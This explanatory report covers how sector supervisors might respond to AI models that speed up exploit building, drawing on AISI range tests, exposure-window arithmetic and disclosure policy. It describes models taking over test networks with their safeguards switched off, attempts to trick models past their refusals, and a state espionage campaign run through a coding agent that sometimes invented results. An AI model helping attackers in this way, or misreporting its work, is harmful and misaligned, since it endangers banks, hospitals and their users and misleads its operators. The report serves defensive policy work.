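# How sector supervisors should respond when a new AI model makes cyberattacks easier

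## What sector supervisors do and what happened in April 2026

A sector supervisor is a public authority that oversees the firms in one sector, such as banking, hospitals, medical devices, electricity grids or water, and can demand information or changes from them. Supervisors have dealt with cyberattacks for years, since a bank locked out of its own records can't make payments. That work got harder on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them largely by itself. Anthropic kept it from general release mainly for that reason, but stronger models have followed. It is still far from settled what a supervisor should do before, during and after such a release.

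### Supervisors and their neighbours

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises the member-owned banks of the United States, is a fair example of what sector supervisors do. Its examiners review information security at every examination. Credit unions must report serious cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours, and they reported 588 between May 2025 and April 2026, according to NCUA's *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026). The agency also sends alerts, and in 2026 it moved these to an application with digital signatures so that credit unions can tell real alerts from forgeries.

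A cybersecurity agency has much less power over a private bank than a supervisor does. The main American one, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), serves all 16 sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure. It publishes warnings and scans the systems of organisations that ask, including more than 300 credit unions. CISA can direct federal agencies, including the NCUA, but it mostly just advises banks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar role and consults British financial regulators about the weaknesses that new AI tools bring.

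AI testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure what a new model can do, for instance by running it against a test network. They do not examine banks or hospitals. Law-enforcement agencies such as the FBI pursue attackers, often after the damage is done. These roles overlap in practice. In April 2026, for example, the NCUA, a sector supervisor, passed on an FBI notice about malware that makes cash machines dispense money. Still, the testing bodies cannot order a bank to do anything, and the supervisors who have that authority may never have used the model.

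### The life of a software flaw

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its makers never intended. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the mistake. A patch is the maker's correction, and it protects a machine only once somebody installs it. A flaw is called a zero-day until the maker issues a patch and an N-day after that, where N is the number of days since the flaw became public.

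Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in NetScaler, went through all these stages. Many organisations use NetScaler to let staff into the internal network from outside, and the flaw let attackers in without a password. SecurityWeek's *Recent NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited as Zero-Day Since August* reports the finding by Mandiant, Google's security unit, that attackers were using the flaw by August 2023. The maker issued a patch on 10 October.

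A patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the program before and after, see which lines changed and work back to the original mistake. This "patch diffing" used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the public exploit for Citrix Bleed took about two weeks to appear, and that the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. Banks and hospitals used those weeks to test a patch and find a quiet night to install it.

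Some firms took longer than a few weeks to patch. In November 2023 an attack through the Citrix Bleed flaw on the US arm of the Chinese bank ICBC stopped some debt brokers from passing on their trades. On 21 November CISA (2023), the FBI and two partner bodies warned that affiliates of the ransomware gang LockBit were exploiting the flaw. Five days later ransomware hit Ongoing Operations, a firm that runs computer systems for credit unions, and about 60 credit unions lost digital banking functions, according to American Banker's *Citrix software bug leads to outages at 60 credit unions*. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the firm had never installed the patch, which had been available for 47 days.

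One of the 60 was Mountain Valley Federal Credit Union in Peru, New York. Its members could use their cards and cash machines but could not bank or pay bills online. Mountain Valley bought its core banking software from FedComp, which was waiting for Trellance, the parent of Ongoing Operations, to repair its systems. Ongoing Operations used NetScaler, a product of Cloud Software Group. The faulty product was therefore three companies away from the credit union, which could not have prevented the outage by taking better care of its own computers. Incidents involving a third party are common. They made up about 73 per cent of the 892 incidents that credit unions reported between September 2023 and May 2024, according to the 2024 edition of NCUA's *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report*.

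Hospitals ran the same product. The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, alerted them on 30 November, seven weeks after the patch. HC3's *Citrix Bleed Vulnerability* (2023) explains that patching did not end sessions that intruders had already hijacked, so administrators also had to close every open connection by hand.

The exposure window is the time between the first working attack on a flaw and the installation of the fix on a given system. For Ongoing Operations it was about three months, and for most of that time only a small group of attackers and investigators understood the danger. Faster patching shortens the window, but an AI model can lengthen it by producing the first working attack sooner.

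Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly AI models can turn security patches into exploits. They gave several models 18 patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and eight in about twelve hours. From the Windows patches it built eight complete attacks, each of which turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's managed update service, which is relatively fast, typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices. Building an exploit from a patch used to take scarce experts weeks and now takes hours, although the Firefox tests used the browser's script engine on its own, and an attacker with an exploit still has to find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection.

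### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. The company chose to hold the model back. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, states that the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require this. About fifty organisations got access for defensive work under a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company had no plan to make the model generally available.

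The technical evidence comes from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Their method was simple. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw, and left it to read, run and test the code. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they pointed each copy of the model at a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to hold a flaw. A final copy then read each bug report and threw out the trivial ones.

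In this way the team found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security and common in firewalls. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings, and together they cost less than $20,000. The model also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, a related system, that gave someone with no account on a file server complete control of it. Anthropic engineers without security training asked for a remote attack of this kind one evening and had a working one the next morning.

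For a supervisor, the comparison with the previous model probably matters more than any single bug. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws, but when researchers asked it to turn a set of Firefox flaws into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability to build exploits as one of the primary reasons for Mythos Preview's restricted release.

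Some of these numbers need caveats. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain attacks, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but software makers had fixed fewer than one per cent of what it had found, so it could describe very few and outsiders could not check the rest. It did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports, which will later let it prove that it held those documents in April. Experts it hired to check 198 reports by hand agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. The model also failed to turn a flaw in the software that separates cloud customers from one another into a working exploit. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could take over a simulated company network that had no active defenders, but not a simulated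 industrial plant.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which they call "a downstream consequence" of its getting better at coding, reasoning and working on its own. Those gains also made it better at repairing software. If Carlini and colleagues are right, a supervisor learns little from what a developer says a product is for, because an upgrade to an ordinary coding assistant can bring the same change. The developer may not foresee the change either. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its best model at the time was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

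### Why supervisors took notice

The week after the announcement, finance ministers, central bankers and regulators met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, Mythos Preview dominated the discussions. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic's caution and said she saw no governance framework for such a case.

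Access to the model was uneven, so some banks knew more about the new risk than their supervisors did. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley already had the model, and the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss it. Yet American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reported that the Treasury's own technology team was still asking for access. Most European regulators had not been able to test the model either. A European bank executive who also lacked access told the Financial Times that the matter was serious if the claims were true but that it was too early to know, which was a reasonable position in mid-April.

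Five IMF staff members made the fullest argument for worry in June. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) expect familiar kinds of attack on a larger scale more than new ones. Banks run the same operating systems, rent from the same few cloud companies and build on the same free software libraries. A flaw in one of these exposes every bank that uses it, and a model that finds and exploits flaws quickly makes it more likely that many banks fail in the same few days. The Citrix Bleed flaw disrupted 60 small credit unions at once through one modest supplier. The fear is that the same could happen at a supplier that half the banking system uses.

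It is still unclear when authorities should act. Bailey said in Washington that rules written too early may miss the target or distort the technology, but that things can get out of control if authorities wait too long.

### What followed, April to December 2026

- Mid-April: OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for security work, to vetted testers only, as The Irish Times also reports.
- May: Google researchers report what may be the first zero-day exploit built with AI help, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber Security Week in Review* (2026).
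- Early June: Anthropic widens its defenders' programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, a figure from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class with safeguards against hacking, to the public, the news in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic opens its strongest models to qualifying security professionals, in three tiers of access.
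- 12–17 November: Microsoft email, US air traffic, Chase and a secret NSA network all suffer outages; the organisations deny any hack and mostly blame upgrades and fixes, writes Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Anthropic would not release the model, but a public model exceeded it only nine weeks later. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

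### The company outside the supervisor's reach

When Ongoing Operations, a supplier to credit unions, went down in 2023, the NCUA could call the affected credit unions but had no power over the firm. Its authority over suppliers had expired in 2001 (Atlanta Fed, 2024). Todd Harper, then the agency's chairman, called this a "regulatory blind spot" and asked Congress to restore the power. The agency's inspector general (NCUA OIG) reached the same conclusion in an audit. US bank regulators have such authority, and the European Banking Authority has gained a power to supervise key technology suppliers.

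These arrangements do not fit AI developers well. Ongoing Operations was a supplier to credit unions, but a new model can put a bank in more danger even if the bank buys nothing from the developer, because attackers can use the model. Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of the most advanced models as largely voluntary and led by the developers, though in the United States Executive Order 14409 now provides for designating models with advanced cyber capabilities. A supervisor can tell a bank to patch faster, test its defences or prepare for a week without its main supplier. But a company that the supervisor usually does not oversee made the decisions that changed the bank's risk in April 2026: when to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards.

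## What counts as a shift in offensive capability

AI models have been getting better at hacking for years, and a supervisor can't treat every release as an emergency. It needs a way to tell an ordinary improvement from one that changes what its firms must do. This distinction depends on cyber uplift, which is how much more successful, faster or less expensive a model makes an attacker's work, compared with the tools available before. A capability shift is a rise in cyber uplift large enough that the assumptions behind a sector's defences no longer hold.

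Whether a new model counts as a shift depends as much on what a sector's defences assume about attackers as on the model itself. A bank that allows itself thirty days to install a patch is assuming that attackers need about that long to build an exploit. A water company that runs its pumps on an obscure old control system may be assuming that attackers won't bother to learn it. A model that writes browser exploits in an afternoon breaks the bank's assumption but may not affect the water company's, so the same release can be a shift for one sector and not for another. Abilities that improve steadily can still cause a shift when they pass the level a sector's defences assume. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, may well be right that the abilities of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are "on trend", but they could still be a shift for some sectors.

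### Five kinds of evidence

People who argue about whether a model "can hack a bank" are often talking about different things.

- A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of exercises that a model solves, such as breaking into one deliberately flawed program.
- Success on a test network means that the model strings many steps together and takes over a whole simulated organisation.
- Uplift to a real attacker depends on who can get the model, what its safeguards block and what that attacker could already do without it.
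- Attacks in the wild are attacks on real victims in which investigators find that AI took part.
- Harm to a sector means that patients, depositors or households lose a service they need, or that trouble at one firm spreads to others.

A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran through the company's coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. It got into only a few of them, and it sometimes invented results, which the human operators had to check. This was an attack in the wild, but it fell far short of harming a sector.

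### What the test networks found

The best public results on test networks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI builds "ranges", which are simulated networks of computers and services that contain security flaws. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

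Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent of the 32-step AISI test on average, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole test, which it did in three tries out of ten. By May a newer version was managing it six times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also took over Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial plant that every earlier model had failed to take over, in three of its ten tries.

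The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find, nobody monitors the range, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. So AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a company network and has no deliberately planted way in.

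AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. Its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's head, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

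Three conditions of the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No human or automated defender fought back during those 15 hours. And a mistake in the setup gave the models more starting access than the designers intended, so it is unclear how they would have done without it. The result is still important, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh wrote that progress in these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

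### When a full score stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it, because its scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Mythos Preview scored 100 per cent on Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises. Adrian and colleagues conclude that the scores stop being informative just when oversight matters most, and that an authority that relies on them, or on a developer's own certificate, will probably underestimate the model.

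ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's script engine into working attacks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on it but only 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months. Since the model already has the maximum score on the original, only the rebuilt version of the two tests can show a supervisor whether the next model is better.

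Testers have tried to avoid saturation by using harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, against 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, against 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite". RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, because exercises against passive targets may be close to saturation. In RAND's tests, one AI model also picked up where another had left off, which saved it time and money. A half-repaired system may therefore take less time and money to attack than most tests suggest.

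Zero Energy saturated the first time it was used, so its success rate cannot rank GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Time and cost still can, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half as much of both. Supervisors should probably ask testers for the time, the cost and a list of what the model failed at before they ask for a success rate.

### From the laboratory to real attackers

Tests with the safeguards off show what a model can do, which is more than a criminal with an ordinary account can get from it. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and attackers can try again, although OpenAI also monitors risky accounts and applies stricter limits to them.

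Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The agency said this was mostly because attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks, which security testers had built for their own work, with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. It added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

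Three weeks earlier, officials at the same agency had said that many new flaws were being found, with more than a thousand patched in the core of Linux in one month, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because attackers may be using AI for work they would have done anyway. The number of AI-assisted attacks would then rise without increasing the total. The total number of attacks and how many succeed matter more to a supervisor than how many use AI.

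Sector-wide harm is so far mostly a forecast. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

### Measuring the exposure window

The exposure window turns an exploit-building result into something a bank or hospital can plan with. Count days from the release of a patch, and let P be the day on which a firm installs it and E the day on which the first working exploit exists. Then

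exposure window = max(0, P − E)

The result never falls below zero, because a firm that patches before anyone has an exploit was not exposed at all. Take an invented firm that patches on day 30:

| Patch installed | First exploit | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 20 | 10 days |
| Day 30 | Day 1 | 29 days |
| Day 15 | Day 1 | 14 days |
| Day 15 | Day 20 | 0 days |

When exploits arrive on day 1 instead of day 20, a firm that still patches on day 30 is exposed for 29 days instead of 10. Halving its patching time to 15 days, which would be hard for most hospitals, still leaves it exposed for 14 days. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to patch by day 11. Before the change, patching that quickly would have prevented the exposure entirely.

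E is negative for zero-days. If attackers have had an exploit for 40 days when the patch comes out, a firm that installs the patch 30 days later has been exposed for 70 days. Halving its patching time would only reduce that to 55 days. Because faster patching does little against zero-days, the firm has to limit what an intruder can reach, detect the intruder quickly, and be able to run without the affected system for a while.

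Real data on E are poor. Adrian and colleagues reproduce a chart of "time-to-exploit", the gap between the publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it. The average has fallen markedly in recent years, and the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication has risen sharply. The trend began well before Mythos Preview, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The chart covers only flaws that attackers exploited. If it groups them by year of publication, the recent averages are too low, because a flaw published in early 2026 can't yet have gone 500 days before its first attack.

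The calculation shows which of a firm's assumptions has failed and by how much, though a firm can be exposed without having been breached.

### How shared software makes one risk out of many

The IMF economists and the ESRB worry less about any single bank being exposed to attack than about all banks being exposed at once. Their argument rests on several premises, some more secure than others.

Banks share software and cloud services, as the Citrix Bleed vulnerability showed. The ESRB says the EU's register of technology suppliers may miss dependencies further down the chain, so supervisors don't know exactly which dependencies banks have in common.

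According to the ESRB, the system has stayed stable partly because attacks have rarely succeeded or overlapped, and because advanced, coordinated ones have taken a lot of time and skill. Defenders also had time to fix flaws. Someone who found a serious flaw would often give the maker up to 90 days to fix it before going public, and after that attackers still had to build an exploit and adapt it to a target.

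The claim about AI is that models remove much of that cost and delay. The ESRB expects the time between the first exploitation of a flaw and its widespread, automated exploitation to shrink from weeks to hours. An attacker could then exploit the same flaw at many firms before most of them had reacted.

The argument also depends on defenders being slower than attackers, and the ESRB lists reasons why they are. Banks must test changes before making them, wait for suppliers, and keep running old systems that weren't designed with security in mind. Staff who assess each flaw separately can't keep up when hundreds of critical ones arrive together. Banks that skip the tests may cause an outage themselves. The ESRB's example is the July 2024 outage that started at the security firm CrowdStrike and by some estimates cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

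Some institutions are hard to replace. If a payment system or clearing house stops, healthy banks can't settle with each other, and customers who see several failures in a week may start moving their money.

Overlap matters because banks that depend on the same product can all fail at once. Suppose each of 100 banks has a one per cent chance of being down in a given week. If their failures are independent, one bank will be down on average, and the chance of 20 or more being down together is practically nil. If all the risk instead comes from one product that every bank uses, the average is still one bank per week, but there is a one per cent chance each week that all 100 fail at once, or roughly once in two years. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that when AI agents share one underlying model, adding more agents never pushes the expected loss in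 the worst cases below a certain floor. The paper is about banks' own use of AI, but the same logic applies to a shared firewall or database.

The weak points are attackers' speed and defenders' slowness. The ESRB concedes that there are few data on how these models perform in real attacks. It expects defence to gain more than offence in the long run, but sees a decisive advantage for attackers in the short to medium term.

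### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics think the alarm exceeded the evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski, who regard AI as important in cyber conflict, point out that developers need enormous capital and gain from announcements that make their products sound dangerous. They also note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. In their view, AI widens the use of existing gaps but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Early 2026 models were also noisy, so firms monitoring their networks could detect them fairly easily.

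Evidence up to the autumn gave this view some support. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

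Zero Energy has since weakened the point about hygiene, because the models got into a network that was reasonably well maintained, though nobody was guarding it. Familiar weaknesses are still a concern, because the IMF economists' original fear was cheap attacks on old weaknesses, which many small banks and hospitals have. The sceptics were right that the predicted wave of attacks did not come in the spring and summer of 2026, but a few quiet months are weak evidence about an event that, in the example above, would happen about once every two years.

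### A hard case: the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, argued that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element of the heist, and that the other steps needed no AI. His account weighs against counting this as the first major AI heist, though it resembles a hypothetical scenario the ESRB had published in July. In that scenario, criminals with frontier models first target firms whose assets are easy to steal and move, and crypto companies suffer the worst damage.

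One way to judge how much the AI mattered is to ask whether the theft could have happened without it. If the attackers could have accessed the same systems through an employee's account, AI made little difference to the result. If the tool had permissions that no single employee had, it mattered a great deal, but the fault lies in how Binance deployed it. Either way, the theft was a real attack with a very large loss, but it is poor evidence of a capability shift because it doesn't show that a new model gave attackers an ability they had lacked. Withholding frontier models from the public would probably not have stopped it. Supervisors of crypto firms should still respond by asking what systems the firms' own AI tools can access.

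### How long a restricted model's lead lasts

Holding a model back gives defenders time only until attackers can get something similar. Closed competitors catch up fastest. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), AISI had found by 2 May that GPT-5.5 performed at the same level, scoring 71.4 per cent on the hardest exercises against Mythos Preview's 68.6, a difference within the margin of error. However, a closed competitor's model still has safeguards, and its developer can ban users.

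Open-weight models are a greater worry than closed ones because anyone can download one, strip out its safeguards and run it unmonitored, and the developer can't take it back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

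The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing institutes examined it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The most serious result on ExploitBench is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

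The lead depended on the task. An open-weight model had partly caught up on weakly defended networks after little more than three months. The lead was still wide in building exploits, an ability that was a main reason for holding Mythos Preview back. The comparison is limited because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards and ran only a few tests on Kimi K3. AISI also warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

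OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model that can take over a network like Zero Energy will arrive between about March and June 2027. A sensible guess for planning is four months, the short end of that range.

### A trigger a supervisor could use

A supervisor could write down its trigger before the next release, in two stages. The first stage, based on ability, begins when an independent tester finds that a model can either build working exploits for software the sector uses widely, faster than the typical firm patches it, or, in at least half its attempts, take over a hardened test network that has no planted attack route. The supervisor then starts to prepare, for instance by collecting current patching times. The second stage, based on access, begins when people the developer has not vetted can use that model, or an equally capable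 one, without effective safeguards, or when the national cybersecurity agency sees attackers using one. The supervisor then requires changes from its firms.

The figure of one half is arbitrary, but the stages rely on work that AISI and its American counterpart already do, and they do not depend on a developer's own label. OpenAI calls a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. That bar is far higher than a hospital on a 30-day patching cycle needs.

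In 2026, the first stage would have begun with Mythos Preview because of its exploits, and GPT-6 Astra would have met the network condition as well. Some of these alarms would be false. A model that succeeds on an undefended cyber range may fail against a security team, and one that never leaves its developer's control may harm nobody. False alarms do little harm in the first stage, which requires little more than paperwork from firms, but they are more serious in the second, where hurried patching can itself bring down a payment system.

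The trigger's misses are more troubling. Kimi K3 would not have set off the first stage, yet the NCSC attributes much of the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks to cheap open models and ready-made frameworks. A less capable model can do more damage than a more capable one if many more attackers use it. The trigger would also have missed the Binance theft, and it would miss any model whose developer refuses outside tests. Once a sector has planned for exploits on day 1, a model that produces them on day 1 is no longer a shift, and the supervisor has to write a new condition, perhaps about attacks that arrive before any patch exists.

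## What software vulnerability disclosure teaches

Security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell first when they find a dangerous flaw, and how long to keep it secret. A supervisor that hears a powerful model is coming faces a similar choice. If it warns only a few firms, the others stay exposed, and if it warns all of them, the news will probably reach attackers too. Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after an agreed or preset period.

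### From finder to publication

Disclosure starts when a finder sends the vendor a private report with the steps needed to reproduce a flaw. The finder may be an academic, a security company or, increasingly, someone checking the output of an AI model. The vendor is whoever maintains the software, from a large company such as Microsoft to a few volunteers. It confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it, and writes and tests a fix. During this period, called the embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. When the embargo ends, the vendor releases the patch and the finder publishes a description, usually under a CVE number, which is a public identifier for that specific flaw.

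Some flaws also need a coordinator, because the vendor doesn't answer or because dozens of vendors share the faulty code. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its staff contact the vendor and help to test patches if necessary. They also tell "downstream" vendors, who build the faulty code into their own products, when the flaw will be made public. Where possible, downstream vendors get the patch privately before then. If the original vendor never replies, CERT/CC warns the downstream vendors anyway, sends a reminder and then publishes.

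Downstream vendors can delay a fix for a long time. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when the original maker has a fix but the companies that must deliver it to users have not done so. The credit unions in the Citrix Bleed outage were at the end of such a chain. A bank or hospital usually learns of a flaw on the day it is published, when attackers do too, because it can't repair the vendor's code and every extra person who knows about the flaw might leak it.

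### Why finders set deadlines

The vendor pays for a fix, but its customers suffer most of the harm if the fix is late. Without a deadline, a vendor can put the work off for years and lose nothing as long as nobody else finds the flaw.

Something similar happened with PHP, a programming language that by some estimates more than 70 per cent of websites use. The history of one serious flaw goes back to an outside audit in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's security team decided by consensus and feared that any fix would break other people's software, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported this flaw and a related one. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top priority and released patches 71 days later. A deadline in 2024 might not have been enough by itself, because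 the team knew of no way at the time to use the flaw to take over a server remotely.

A deadline pressures a vendor only if the vendor believes that the finder will publish even without a fix. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* therefore promises publication 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch is available. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule in October 2000. It may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard.

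Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, told vendors their deadline in each report (Project Zero 2019). Under its *90+30 policy*, which dates from 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing details of the vulnerability, so that users could install the patch.

On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that it would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, fixed or not. The number is 90 for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. This is when the details come out under each rule, if nobody makes an exception:

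| Rule | Fix on day 10 | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 83 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 40 | Day 77 | Day 113 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

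Under the old rule, if the vendor released a patch on time, a bank had 30 days to install it before the flaw's details came out. Now the bank's time depends on how fast its vendor works. A vendor that takes 10 days to release a patch leaves its customers 80 days to install it, and one that takes 83 days leaves them a week. From January 2028, a vendor that takes 47 days will leave its customers running software with a published flaw and no patch for 17 days. A regulated firm will have to protect itself in another way during those days, such as by switching off a feature or filtering traffic, and its supervisor could ask now whether it is able to.

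Silvanovich argues that the quiet period after a patch has lost most of its value, because attackers with AI models can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched is also less useful than it was. If the chance that somebody else finds the flaw is r each day, the chance that it stays secret for t days is (1 − r)^t. When r is 0.1 per cent, the flaw has a 91 per cent chance of staying secret for 90 days. When r is 2 per cent, the chance is 16 per cent for 90 days and 55 per cent for 30. These daily rates are invented, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, and gives this as a reason for shortening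 the company's own disclosure deadline.

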